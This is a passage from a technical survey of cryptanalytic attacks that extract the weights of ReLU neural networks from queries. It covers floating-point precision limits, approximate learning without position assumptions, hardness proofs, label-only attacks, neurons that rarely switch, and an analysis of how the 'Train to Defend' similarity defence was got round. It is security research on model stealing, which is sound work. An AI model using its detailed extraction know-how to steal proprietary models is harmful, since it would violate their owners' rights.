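Abad and colleagues tested this trade-off on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 neurons. They started with a short step and doubled it until the slopes at the new point no longer matched the first measurement. The next table gives the median error in a recovered neuron. The error is the largest deviation in any weight or in the bias after rescaling the weight vector to length one. Each cell lists the result for random weights first, then for trained weights.

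| Arithmetic | Error with short steps | Error with long steps | Accepted steps that crossed a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4·10⁻¹⁰ / 1·10⁻¹⁰ | 5·10⁻¹⁵ / 3·10⁻¹⁵ | none |
| 32-bit | 0.003 / 0.0008 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 55% / 44% |
| 16-bit | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.25 | 15% / 3.5% |

In 64-bit arithmetic, the longer steps made the result more than ten thousand times as accurate but required about 55,000 queries per neuron instead of 1,570. In 32-bit arithmetic, they made the result less accurate because rounding errors hid the changes of slope that should have stopped the doubling. Abad and colleagues attribute the lower crossing rates in 16-bit arithmetic to a stricter acceptance threshold, which ended the doubling earlier, so the lower rates do not indicate greater reliability.

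*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a related measurement from an attack on networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. When the network's outputs were rounded to four decimals, the score for recovering weight directions was 0.33 with a step of 0.01 and 0.92 with a step of 0.30. Longer steps add their own error in a GELU network because a smooth function bends everywhere, but in a ReLU network they add no such error until they leave the cell.

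### What δ does not measure

Rounding also affects the midpoint comparisons in Algorithm 1. Rounded slopes of the same function are rarely exactly equal, so the extractor needs a tolerance larger than the rounding error and smaller than the change of slope at any kink.

Definition 1 sets no minimum for that change. Its margins concern only the positions and directions of the hyperplanes, which stay the same if a neuron's output weight shrinks. The network

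10⁻²⁰ · φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(2x − y + 2)

is therefore still 0.01-regular. At (3, 0) its exact output is −8 + 10⁻²⁰, which a 64-bit number rounds to −8, and the kink at x = 2 disappears. A large δ alone thus does not guarantee that an extractor can find every neuron in floating-point arithmetic.

Missing this neuron changes the output little except at enormous inputs, so an extractor who can accept a small error does not need to find it. Carlini and colleagues accordingly describe an idealised attack, which assumes infinite precision and recovers the function exactly, and a practical one, which aims for outputs within some ε of the original on all but a small fraction of inputs.

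In 64-bit arithmetic, the practical version reproduced the trained 128-neuron network to within about 3·10⁻⁸ on all permitted inputs. For the same architecture, Carlini and colleagues report a worst-case error of about 34 for the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues. Both attacks search for the same kinks, so the difference probably comes largely from how they handle rounding.

Errors also grow from layer to layer, because the extractor uses the recovered first layer to compute the inputs of the second. Carlini and colleagues recovered first-layer weights to about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶, which grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer. An error of that size can prevent recovery of the third. They therefore added a refinement step that roughly doubles the bits of precision in the recovered layers, as far as floating-point precision allows.

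Daniely and Granot have no comparable step. They describe their work as "mostly theoretical in nature" because real outputs have a limited number of bits, and they leave queries and outputs of machine precision to future work.

### Two hidden layers need smaller steps still

For two hidden layers, Lemma 2 gives

δ = 1 / (20(dM² + 2)² · q⁴ · d^1.5 · 2^(2d)).

With the same d, q and M as before, log₂(1/δ) rises only from 1,601 to about 1,633. But some pieces of the second-layer boundaries are parallel to first-layer hyperplanes regardless of the noise, so the formula has no valid proof for Definition 1 as written.

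The layer test in Algorithm 7 adds a much larger factor, because its steps, of length δ′, must not reach any of the other critical hyperplanes. Daniely and Granot allow for up to 2^(2(d₁ + d₂)) of them and choose δ′ so that

2^(2(d₁ + d₂)) · δ′√2 / (δ√π) ≤ 2^(−d−1) / m²,

where m is the number of candidates. With 10 inputs, layers of 10 and 35 neurons and 395 candidates, δ′ can be at most about 3·10⁻³⁶ times δ. A change of slope over such a short distance is far too small to appear in a 64-bit output of ordinary size.

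Much of this factor comes from a loose upper bound of 2^90 on the number of critical hyperplanes. Each second-layer neuron has at most 2^10 − 1 = 1,023, so there are at most 35·1,023 + 10 = 35,815 in total. If we use 35,815 in the same inequality, δ′ can be about 10⁻¹³ times δ. For δ = 0.01, the steps would then be about 10⁻¹⁵ long, still barely above the rounding error of a 64-bit floating-point number near 1.

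## Learning a network without position assumptions

No single δ works for every network, because two hyperplanes can be arbitrarily close together. An extractor who accepts a small error does not have to tell such hyperplanes apart, which makes the position conditions unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer.

### Two neurons that almost coincide

For a small s > 0, compare

φ(x) + φ(x + s) and 2φ(x + s/2).

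The first function has kinks at −s and 0, and the second has a single kink halfway between them. Both are zero to the left of −s and equal 2x + s to the right of 0. In between, the first is larger by a hat that peaks at s/2, so the integral of the squared difference is

2 ∫₀^(s/2) t² dt = s³/12.

For s = 0.01, the two functions differ by at most 0.005. If x is a standard Gaussian, the mean squared difference is at most 3.3·10⁻⁸. One function has two neurons and the other has one, but only queries between −s and 0 can distinguish them.

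The two functions are close everywhere because the hyperplanes are parallel. If one is slightly tilted, as in

φ(x) + φ(x + θy) and φ(2x + θy),

each fixed y gives the same comparison with s = θ|y|. For θ = 0.01 and standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared difference is at most about 5.3·10⁻⁸. But at (−5, 1000) the first function is 5 and the second is 0. Whether one neuron can replace two therefore depends on which inputs count.

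### Scanning a line instead of bisecting it

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* turns this observation into an algorithm. The network F has k neurons with output weights of 1 or −1, weight vectors of length at most R and biases of at most B. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm returns a one-hidden-layer network F′ such that

E[(F(x) − F′(x))²] ≤ ε

for standard Gaussian x. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/η). Neurons may be parallel, coincide or cancel, but the extractor needs upper bounds on k, R and B to set the parameters.

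The extractor proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random line and cut a long stretch of it into intervals of equal length r.
2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the affine function that F computes there.
3. Subtract the affine functions of every pair of intervals, in both orders. For each difference ℓ, record φ(ℓ) as a candidate neuron, unless its weights or bias are too large.
4. Query F at random Gaussian inputs and use least squares to fit the answers with a weighted sum of the candidates plus an affine function.

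(In the second step, the printed routine for the constant term returns the affine function's value at the line's base point x₀. Subtracting the inner product of the gradient with x₀ corrects this.)

A network with one input shows what the list of candidates contains. Let

F(x) = φ(x − 1.3) + φ(x − 1.31) − φ(x − 2.8),

and let the intervals be 0.5 long, with midpoints at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on.

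| Midpoints | Affine function |
|---|---|
| up to 1.25 | 0 |
| 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 | 2x − 2.61 |
| from 3.25 | x + 0.19 |

The differences are 2x − 2.61, −x + 2.8 and x + 0.19. Each can take either sign, which gives six distinct candidates. φ(2x − 2.61) − φ(x − 2.8) equals F except between 1.3 and 1.31, and its mean squared error is about 1.4·10⁻⁸. The first term equals 2φ(x − 1.305), the merged neuron. The candidate φ(x + 0.19) does not correspond to any neuron, and least squares can give it a weight of zero.

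Because the extractor compares all pairs, it doesn't need to locate kinks or count the neurons that caused each one. If a kink is at least 2r from its neighbours, the intervals just before and after it lie in the two adjoining pieces, so the list contains that neuron exactly, up to sign. Measurements in an interval that contains a kink may be wrong, but they only add useless candidates. Repeated affine functions, which can make a bisection fail, are also harmless here.

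### How the proof handles clusters

The proof has to show that kinks too close to separate come from neurons that the extractor can merge. Chen, Klivans and Meka call two neurons φ(⟨v, x⟩ − b) and φ(⟨v′, x⟩ − b′) (Δ, α)-close if

|sin ∠(v, v′)| ≤ Δ and ‖bv′ − b′v‖ ≤ α‖v‖‖v′‖.

When the unit vectors point in the same direction, the second condition limits the distance between the hyperplanes, so the neurons φ(x) and φ(x + s) are (0, s)-close.

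On a random line, with probability at least 1 − η, the kinks of two neurons that are not close are separated by at least a constant times

Δη² / (k⁴(√d + √log(k/η))),

where α is a constant times Δ√log(k/η). The interval length r has the same form. A group of kinks with gaps below 2r can then arise only from neurons that are all close to one another.

Let ℓ(x) = ⟨v\*, x⟩ − b\* be the change in the affine function from one side of such a cluster to the other. If v\* is not too short, every neuron in the cluster is close to ℓ, and some combination a⁺φ(ℓ) + a⁻φ(−ℓ) approximates their sum. The proof uses two terms because neurons in the cluster may be active on opposite sides.

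If v\* is very short, ℓ gives a poor estimate of the hyperplanes' position. But the affine functions on the two sides then nearly agree, so the whole cluster is nearly affine. For example, φ(x) − φ(x + s) equals 0 for x ≤ −s and −s for x ≥ 0, so the constant −s/2 approximates it to within s/2 everywhere. Another example is a hat much narrower than r, which the extractor can replace with zero.

Some kinks may lie outside the scanned stretch, but with high probability these belong to neurons with small weights, which are almost constant on Gaussian inputs. For example, the neuron φ(0.001x + 1) has its kink at −1000, and replacing it with the constant 1 causes a root-mean-square error of about 0.001.

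### The price of dropping the margin

Without a margin, the number of queries must grow faster than logarithmically with the required accuracy. Chen, Klivans and Meka show this with a narrow hat function. A hat of width s and height s/2, placed between −1 and 1, has a mean square of at least 0.02s³ under a Gaussian input. If this exceeds 4ε, no single answer can be within ε of both the hat and the zero function, so the extractor must detect whether the hat is present. For ε = 10⁻¹², hats wider than about 0.00058 meet this condition. About 3,400 of them fit side by side, and a deterministic extractor needs at least one query for each.

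The same example shows why a bound on the size of the function's output cannot replace the bound R on the weights. Multiplying a hat of width s by s^(−3/2) keeps its mean square roughly constant as s shrinks, but finding the hat still takes about 1/s queries.

The upper bound is polynomial but very large. With d = 784, k = 100, η = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the formula for r gives about 3·10⁻¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. The bound grows quickly as the required accuracy increases, because the proof's final error shrinks only as Δ^(2/9). Halving the root-mean-square error requires intervals about 23 times shorter and more than 500 times as many pairs.

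With the printed choices, the number of intervals also grows roughly as 1/η³, whereas the theorem states a rate of log(1/η). The extractor can achieve the stated rate by running the algorithm several times, each with a fixed failure probability, and keeping the network that best fits fresh queries.

### Approximate and exact recovery

The following table compares this result with Theorem 1, the exact result for one hidden layer.

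| | Daniely and Granot, Theorem 1 | Chen, Klivans and Meka |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one neuron per kink on the axis, plus an affine term | a weighted sum of candidates, possibly many more than F has neurons |
| Error | none | mean squared error of at most ε |
| Inputs covered | every input | standard Gaussian inputs, on average |
| Conditions on the weights | δ-regularity | bounds on their size |
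| Known in advance | δ | upper bounds on k, R and B |
| Growth in queries | logarithmic in 1/δ | polynomial in 1/ε |

An approximation with a small mean squared error can still be far off at points where a Gaussian input rarely lands. The neuron φ(x − 10) has a mean square of about 10⁻²⁵, so the zero function approximates it with only that much mean squared error, but is off by 90 at x = 100. The guarantee also may not hold for real inputs such as photographs, since their distribution can be very different from a Gaussian.

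Liu's result, described earlier, lies between the two because it bounds the error at every point of a chosen ball but requires a minimum angle between non-parallel neurons.

### Deeper networks can resist any choice of queries

For deeper networks, accepting an error may not be enough. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove a hardness result for an extractor who can choose every input. It relies on pseudorandom functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit that depends on a secret key. To anyone without the key, the answers look like coin tosses, even on strings they choose, so polynomially many queries barely help them predict the answer for a new string.

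Suppose a ReLU network of polynomial size with L hidden layers computes such a function f. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues extend it to real inputs z by adding two hidden layers. The first part of the extension turns each coordinate t into a bit with a steep ramp, for example

(φ(t) − φ(t − c))/c,

which is 0 for t ≤ 0 and 1 for t ≥ c. On the ramp the result is not a bit, so a second part subtracts a penalty large enough to make the final output zero. The output is then

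φ(f(sign(z)) − penalty(z)),

where sign(z) replaces each coordinate with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The penalty does not depend on the key, so an extractor who knew f(sign(z)) could calculate the network's output at z without querying it. Querying points close to z would reveal nothing more about the key. The construction hides the boundaries of the neurons inside f, because the inputs to those neurons change only when some coordinate is on its ramp, where the network's output is zero.

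Therefore, no efficient extractor can achieve a mean squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs for all networks with L + 2 hidden layers. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, pseudorandom functions with L = 4 exist, so the result applies to six hidden layers. The Learning with Errors assumption gives the same conclusion for some constant number of layers.

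Chen, Gollakota and colleagues leave open the case of networks with more than one hidden layer but less than this depth. They expect a full answer to be difficult because it seems closely related to an old question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

The theorem concerns worst-case weights. The ramp above is flat beyond c only because the slopes of two neurons cancel exactly, a coincidence that general position normally excludes. Small changes to the weights would leave a slight slope there, and exact answers might then reveal something about f. The theorem does not show whether such perturbed networks are also hard to extract.

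### Random examples are much weaker than queries

Most hardness results concern a learner who cannot choose the inputs and receives only random examples, pairs (x, N(x)) with x drawn from a fixed distribution. For two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove two such results:

- A polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a mean squared error of 1/poly(d) would give a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for Learning with Rounding, a cryptographic problem about rounded inner products.
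- Any algorithm based on statistical queries needs more than polynomially many of them or an extremely small tolerance. A statistical query returns an average over the random examples, to within that tolerance, and not the output at a chosen input. This result needs no cryptographic assumption.

One proof of the second result uses parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues acknowledge that this family is not hard for every kind of algorithm, since Gaussian elimination recovers the set from ordinary examples. An extractor who can choose inputs can recover the set even more easily, in d queries, by setting one bit to 1 at a time.

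Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) conclude in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that general position would not make random examples sufficient for learning a slightly deeper architecture. They let an adversary choose the weights, then add independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias. The learner receives examples with standard Gaussian inputs and must achieve a small mean squared error with probability at least 3/4. It may return any function, not necessarily a network.

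Theorem 3.1 states that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can do this for networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output neuron. A corollary extends the result to networks whose weight matrices all have a smallest singular value of at least 1/poly(d), which keeps the matrices away from rank deficiency.

A local pseudorandom generator stretches n secret bits into n^s bits, where s can be any constant above 1. It computes each generated bit by applying one fixed rule to k secret bits, where k is constant and the positions are public. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the generated bits from random ones. In the proof, the network's input encodes a list of k positions and its output is the corresponding generated bit. A successful learner could predict the bits for lists it has not seen, which would break the generator.

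The noise does not help the learner, because the proof does not depend on coincidences. Daniely and colleagues design the network so that, outside narrow bands of network inputs, each decisive neuron receives a value that is either at most −1 or well above zero. They make the noise in the weights small enough that it almost never shifts any of these values by more than 1/2, so the neurons stay in the same states, as with hidden boundaries.

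### Why the two-hidden-layer extraction theorem survives

These results do not contradict Theorem 3, mainly because its extractor chooses the inputs. For the networks in the proof by Daniely and colleagues, an extractor could query one input for each list of positions and store the answers in a table. There are at most n^k lists, which is polynomial because k is constant. The table is enough to predict the output except in the narrow bands, which have little effect on the mean squared error.

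The networks also fall outside Theorem 3 because they have an extra ReLU on the output, and because their output is constant around almost every Gaussian input, which violates the condition on partial derivatives. They can still meet the conditions on rank and width, since the hardness result holds even if every hidden layer is as wide as the input. Those conditions help an extractor that can use them to choose inputs, but they do not make learning from random examples easy.

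The next table lists the negative results by the access they assume.

| Source | Network | Access | Weights | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | two hidden layers | Gaussian examples | worst case | Learning with Rounding |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | two hidden layers | statistical queries | worst case | none |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | six hidden layers | chosen inputs | worst case | decisional Diffie–Hellman |
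| Daniely and colleagues | two hidden layers, ReLU output | Gaussian examples | randomly perturbed | local pseudorandom generators |
| Daniely and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU output | examples with noisy bits as inputs | randomly perturbed | local pseudorandom generators |

Gaussian examples are enough to learn a network with one hidden layer and no output ReLU when its weights are non-degenerate. Daniely and colleagues credit Awasthi and co-authors with a 2021 polynomial-time algorithm for this case that also handles biases.

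### Noisy answers and neurons that never switch

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that polynomially small Gaussian noise in the labels is enough to make networks with one hidden layer hard to learn from Gaussian examples. The result relies on a continuous version of the Learning with Errors assumption.

Chen, Klivans and Meka suggested that suitable noise in the answers might provably protect a network from extraction. The 2024 result does not establish this, because its learner cannot choose inputs. Liu's algorithm chooses its inputs and tolerates small errors in the answers when the angle condition holds.

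A different obstacle appears when the extractor sees only the predicted label. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines such an attack, which was supposed to need a number of queries polynomial in the number of neurons. In networks trained on images of digits and clothing, some neurons stayed active on Gaussian inputs, and switching them off would in practice have required a number of queries exponential in the depth. Missing these neurons causes errors in deeper layers even with arbitrary precision. The paper proposes another algorithm that can recover neurons despite the presence of these always-active ones. Unlike the cryptographic results, this evidence comes from trained networks and does not rule out a better way to choose the queries.

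## Whether trained networks meet the conditions

For one hidden layer, random weights almost surely avoid the exact coincidences that Definition 1 forbids. But training, and sometimes pruning, changes the weights before anyone tries to extract them. A network's owner can also deliberately push the weights towards these coincidences.

### What a random start guarantees

Daniely and Granot argue that a trained network is also "very likely" to be regular because training begins from random weights, but they do not prove it.

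Part of the claim can be proved for plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. A step can move random weights onto a set of measure zero with positive probability only if it collapses a region of positive volume to zero volume. With the loss L(w) = λw²/2, for example, a step takes w to (1 − ηλ)w, which is zero for every w if η = 1/λ, but only for w = 0 otherwise. The usual losses of a ReLU network are piecewise smooth, and the same reasoning applies to each piece. For almost every step size, the probability of an exact coincidence therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

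This reasoning requires every weight and bias to start at a random value. The 20-layer networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* start with random weights but zero biases, and Definition 1 rules out even one zero bias. Training normally changes the biases, but a neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, so its bias stays at zero unless some other update reaches it. Such a neuron poses no difficulty for an extractor who searches along a line away from the origin.

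Training can also shrink the margin without producing a coincidence. Suppose one pixel is zero in every training image, so its first-layer weights get no gradient from the data. If weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step, these weights shrink to about 0.00005 of their starting values after 100,000 steps. With 784 inputs, a typical coordinate of a unit normal is 1/28, or about 0.036. If the other weights keep their usual size, the coordinate for this pixel falls to about 2·10⁻⁶, and δ can be no larger than that. Random initialisation is therefore a good reason to expect δ to be positive, but not to expect any particular value.

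### Pruned weights

Pruning sets many weights, usually the smallest ones, to exactly zero, so pruned networks occupy a set of zero volume in weight space. Daniely and Granot note that pruning may violate their general-position assumption, which would put pruned networks outside the scope of their result.

A single zero weight in the first layer violates Definition 1. If an owner prunes 90 per cent of the weights at random, Algorithm 6 misses about 90 of 100 first-layer neurons, but searching along a random line finds them, as it does in convolutional layers. Removing whole neurons causes no such problem, because it leaves an ordinary smaller network.

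In a network with two hidden layers, pruning can leave a second-layer neuron with a single input. If the remaining weight is positive and the bias negative, no query can distinguish it from a first-layer neuron, as in the earlier example. With ten first-layer neurons, a second-layer neuron keeps exactly one of its ten weights with probability

10 · 0.1 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

If the signs are random, a quarter of these neurons have the required signs, so about one in ten second-layer neurons is ambiguous. With 256 first-layer neurons, the chance of keeping exactly one weight is below 10⁻¹⁰. The problem therefore mainly affects narrow, heavily pruned layers.

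### What labels alone reveal

Many services return only the predicted class. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a supposedly polynomial-time attack for this "hard-label" setting. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, the attack assumes unrestricted inputs, sufficiently precise arithmetic and a fully connected ReLU network whose architecture the attacker knows. It also implicitly assumes that, for every neuron, the attacker can find points where the neuron's boundary meets the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes.

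Labels reveal a neuron only through bends in the decision boundary. If two classes have the scores y and φ(x), the boundary is y = 0 for x < 0 and y = x for x > 0, so it bends at the origin, where the neuron switches.

Biswas and colleagues state the conditions under which such a bend can be used:

- Only one neuron switches at the point.
- The same two classes compete on both sides.
- The neuron's boundary and the decision boundary cross transversely, which means that their normals are linearly independent.
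- The switch changes the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

The decision boundary can also bend where several neurons switch at once, or where a third class replaces one of the two it separates, and an extractor may mistake such a bend for one caused by a single neuron. Conversely, Biswas and colleagues point out that a neuron can switch at a point on the decision boundary without visibly bending it. The following examples have two classes and two inputs, and D = 1 − φ(x) − φ(−x) − φ(y) − φ(−y), which is positive inside a diamond around the origin.

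| Scores of the two classes | Decision boundary | Neuron in question | Visible from labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y and φ(x) | y = φ(x) | φ(x) | yes, as a bend at the origin |
| x + φ(x) and 0 | x = 0 | φ(x) | no, its hyperplane is the decision boundary |
| x + φ(y) and −x + φ(y) | x = 0 | φ(y) | no, it adds the same amount to both scores |
| D + 0.1φ(x − 5) and 0 | the edge of the diamond | φ(x − 5) | no, its hyperplane never meets the decision boundary |

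Deleting any of the three invisible neurons leaves every label unchanged, so no number of label queries can detect it. Numerical scores would reveal all three. The neurons φ(x) and φ(y) are invisible because of exact coincidences that a small change to the weights would remove. The neuron φ(x − 5) stays invisible under small changes, so networks with such a neuron occupy positive volume in parameter space. General position in the sense of Definition 1 does not help here, because its conditions concern the kinks of the output, not where they lie relative to the decision boundary.

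Labels also do not determine the output layer. Biswas and colleagues observe that multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding the same function to all of them, leaves every label unchanged.

Even a visible bend in the decision boundary gives less information than a kink in a numerical output. For a first-layer neuron, a kink directly gives the direction of the weight vector, while a bend only confines that vector to a two-dimensional plane that also contains the boundary's normal. With at least three inputs, two bends of the same neuron determine the direction if their planes differ. Deeper neurons need enough varied bends to satisfy a rank condition, which Biswas and colleagues state explicitly.

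In their experiments, the program had access to the networks' internals, including some of the true weights, so the results do not test whether label queries alone can meet these conditions. Even with this help, the reconstructed networks agreed with two CIFAR-10 image classifiers on only 56 and 58 per cent of labels. On the two smallest synthetic networks, agreement was between 98.9 and 99.9 per cent.

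### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron that is active on practically every query produces no kinks to measure. In the second-layer neuron

φ(φ(x) + φ(y + b) − b − 1),

the first-layer neuron φ(y + b) is active whenever y > −b. There the b's cancel and the output is φ(φ(x) + y − 1). For b = 10, a standard Gaussian y falls below −10 with probability of about 8·10⁻²⁴, so random Gaussian inputs give no practical information about b. A well-chosen query does. At (15, −20) the output is 4 for b = 10 and 0 for b = 30.

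Some neurons in deeper layers stay active on every input. For example, if h is the output of a ReLU, φ(h + 1) is always active, since h is never negative. Such a neuron's parameters are ambiguous, as with hidden boundaries, because later biases can compensate for any increase in its own bias. If a neuron is only almost always active, the difficulty is finding an input that turns it off. To recover the network's function, the extractor needs only the always-active neuron's affine contribution to the next layer.

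*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* measured how often neurons switch in trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. Ito, Miura and Todo trained five networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, with average accuracies of 94.7 and 84.8 per cent respectively. For each layer, they measured the lowest probability that any neuron was active on Gaussian inputs, and the lowest probability that any was inactive. These probabilities fell exponentially with depth.

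They then collected a million points where the decision boundary bends. If a neuron is active with probability p, its share of these points was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), the probability that two independent random inputs put it in different states. This probability is 0.5 for a neuron that is active on half of inputs, but about 0.000002 for one that is inactive on only one input in a million. The attacker therefore has to collect about 250,000 times as many points to find one from the second neuron as from the first.

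An attacker can overlook an always-off neuron without harm on typical inputs, where the neuron contributes nothing, but overlooking an always-on neuron distorts the recovery of the next layer. Ito and co-authors removed one always-on neuron from the ninth layer of each network and tried to recover the tenth. More data at first reduced the angle between the true and recovered weights, but the improvement then levelled off. The angle was smaller in wider networks. According to the fitted curves, quadrupling the width reduces it to about 46 per cent of its value for MNIST and 35 per cent for Fashion-MNIST.

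The effect resembles leaving a variable out of a regression. Let w_k be the next neuron's weight on the missing neuron, and let α > 0 measure how strongly the missing neuron's output varies. The paper's upper bound on the error contains a factor that equals α|w_k| by an equation in the proof, so the error vanishes if w_k = 0. A pruned connection, which can violate the regularity conditions, would therefore help the extractor here.

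Ito and co-authors report that, in earlier work, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none of these neurons in their network, and that the 2025 paper on the label-only attack called them rare. They do seem to be rare at moderate depth. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito and the same co-authors tested a trained network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. After they excluded always-on and always-off neurons from layers two to five, 510 of the 512 neurons remained. In their smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, they recovered every neuron except the always-off and almost always-off ones.

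Their objection is therefore strongest for very deep networks. Their remedy recovers a network whose output is correct as long as the almost constant neurons stay in their usual states. This condition fails for only a tiny fraction of Gaussian inputs, but an exact theorem has to cover those too.

### Too few equations in deeper layers

Depth still causes difficulties when the network's outputs are numerical. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier methods had recovered neurons' signatures in networks of at most three layers. One reason is that the equations for a deeper neuron's weights can be underdetermined, and solving them then gives wrong weights.

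For example, suppose only five first-layer neurons and eight second-layer neurons are active around some input. The eight second-layer outputs can then vary in at most five independent directions. A kink of a third-layer neuron there gives at most five independent equations for its eight weights on the active neurons, and none for its weights on the inactive ones. Kinks at other inputs can supply the missing equations only if different neurons are active there. If the same neurons are active at every kink the extractor can find, small changes to the weights do not help, so ruling out exact coincidences is not enough to meet this requirement.

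*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes a related failure when queries return only labels. If the activation patterns are strongly biased, observations from different neurons can appear to come from the same one, and the extractor recovers the signature of a neuron that does not exist. Shen and colleagues note a similar risk with numerical outputs, where observations of a neuron in a deeper layer occasionally agree well enough to look like a neuron in the current layer. *Navigating the Deep* found that the usual safeguard, which relies on deeper layers contributing relatively few critical points, works only in shallow networks.

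A successful attack gives little evidence about whether trained networks meet these conditions if the program can read the network's internal states or the network's weights were not learned. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested their label-only attack on trained networks with a program that could read the internal states. They later demonstrated the attack using queries alone, but on a network whose weights were constructed rather than learned. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) repeated their sign test on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the test failed to recover all the signs in the deep layers.

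### Training neurons to be similar

An owner might try to prevent extraction by deliberately violating the conditions. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence against this kind of extraction, which aims to eliminate the "neuron uniqueness" that the attacks need. If two neurons always switched together, the subtraction at a kink would give only the sum of their contributions.

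As Wu and colleagues describe the method, Kurian and Aysu train the network with the loss

L_task + λ Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²,

where L_task measures the errors on the task and the sum runs over selected pairs of neurons in the same layer. The penalty pulls the weights of each pair together. It can compete with the task loss, so the owner uses λ and the number of pairs to balance protection against accuracy. Because existing attacks work layer by layer, Kurian and Aysu also consider protecting only the first layer. The trained network needs no extra computation when it answers queries.

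They report that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. In a 2025 NC State University release, Kurian expressed confidence in the mechanism, while Aysu expected attackers to "eventually find a way around" security measures.

The penalty pulls w_i and w_j together but does not make them exactly equal. One gradient step on the penalty for a single pair multiplies the difference w_i − w_j by 1 − 4ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01 the factor is 0.96, so 1,000 steps shrink the difference by a factor of about 5·10¹⁷, but not to zero. In practice, the task loss can keep the weights much further apart.

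Even exactly equal weights would not make the neurons switch together, because the penalty does not apply to the biases. If the biases differ, the neurons' hyperplanes are parallel, and an extractor can separate them by using steps shorter than the gap between them.

If the biases were equal too, the neurons would share a hyperplane, and the extractor could still recover the function. Wu and colleagues also note that an extractor can reuse one recovered signature for neurons with identical weights and biases. In the extreme case, a defence based on similar neurons can therefore hide the stored weights but does not by itself protect the function.

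### Similar weights without shared kinks

The defence could still work if the hyperplanes were distinct but closer together than the extractor's steps. Wu and colleagues derive the condition for this. At a kink of neuron i, a step of length ε in both directions along v also makes neuron j switch exactly if

|z_j| < ε · |⟨w_j, v⟩|,

where z_j is neuron j's pre-activation at the kink. (This is the first-layer version, with v as a direction in the input space.) The similarity of w_i and w_j does not appear in the condition.

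The neurons φ(x + 2y − 2) and φ(1.01x + 1.99y − 2.05) have weights that differ by 0.01 in each coordinate. At (2, 0), the first neuron switches and the second has a pre-activation of −0.03. A step along the x-axis reaches the second neuron's kink only if it is longer than 0.03/1.01, or about 0.03, so a step of 0.001 isolates the first neuron.

To see how often double crossings occur, Wu and colleagues tested six protected networks that Kurian and Aysu published. All six were trained on MNIST and have 784 inputs and one numerical output. At each kink the attack's search found, Wu and colleagues tried 1,571 directions and used the true weights to check which first-layer neurons switched. No probe crossed two first-layer boundaries at step sizes of 10⁻⁵·⁵, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴·⁵. The table shows how many did at longer steps.

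| Hidden layers | Kinks | Probes per step size | Double crossings at 10⁻⁴ | Double crossings at 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of width 8 | 74 | 116,254 | 0 | 715 (0.6%) |
| 2 of width 16 | 187 | 293,777 | 0 | 502 (0.2%) |
| 3 of width 16 | 192 | 301,632 | 0 | 19 (0.006%) |
| 8 of width 16 | 175 | 274,925 | 0 | 138 (0.05%) |
| 2 of width 32 | 192 | 301,632 | 15 (0.005%) | 4,436 (1.5%) |
| 2 of width 64 | 192 | 301,632 | 0 | 10,385 (3.4%) |

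The number of probes overstates the independent evidence, because all 1,571 probes at a kink start from the same point. The 15 double crossings in the width-32 network could all come from one kink. The search may also have missed some pairs of kinks that were very close together, but a step of 10⁻⁴·⁵ was always short enough for the kinks it found. The table omits unprotected networks, so it does not show whether the penalty made double crossings more common at 10⁻³.

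### Why the original attack failed

The original attack failed at a later stage, when grouping measurements that came from the same neuron. It matched two measurements if enough of their weight ratios agreed. With 784 inputs, ten agreeing coordinates were enough, however much the other 774 differed. The attack also linked matches into chains, so if A matched B and B matched C, it assigned all three to one neuron even if A and C were clearly different.

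Similar weights produce many such false matches. Wu and colleagues found between 83 and 50,074 of them in the four protected networks with two hidden layers, and these involved every first-layer neuron. They found none in unprotected networks of the same sizes.

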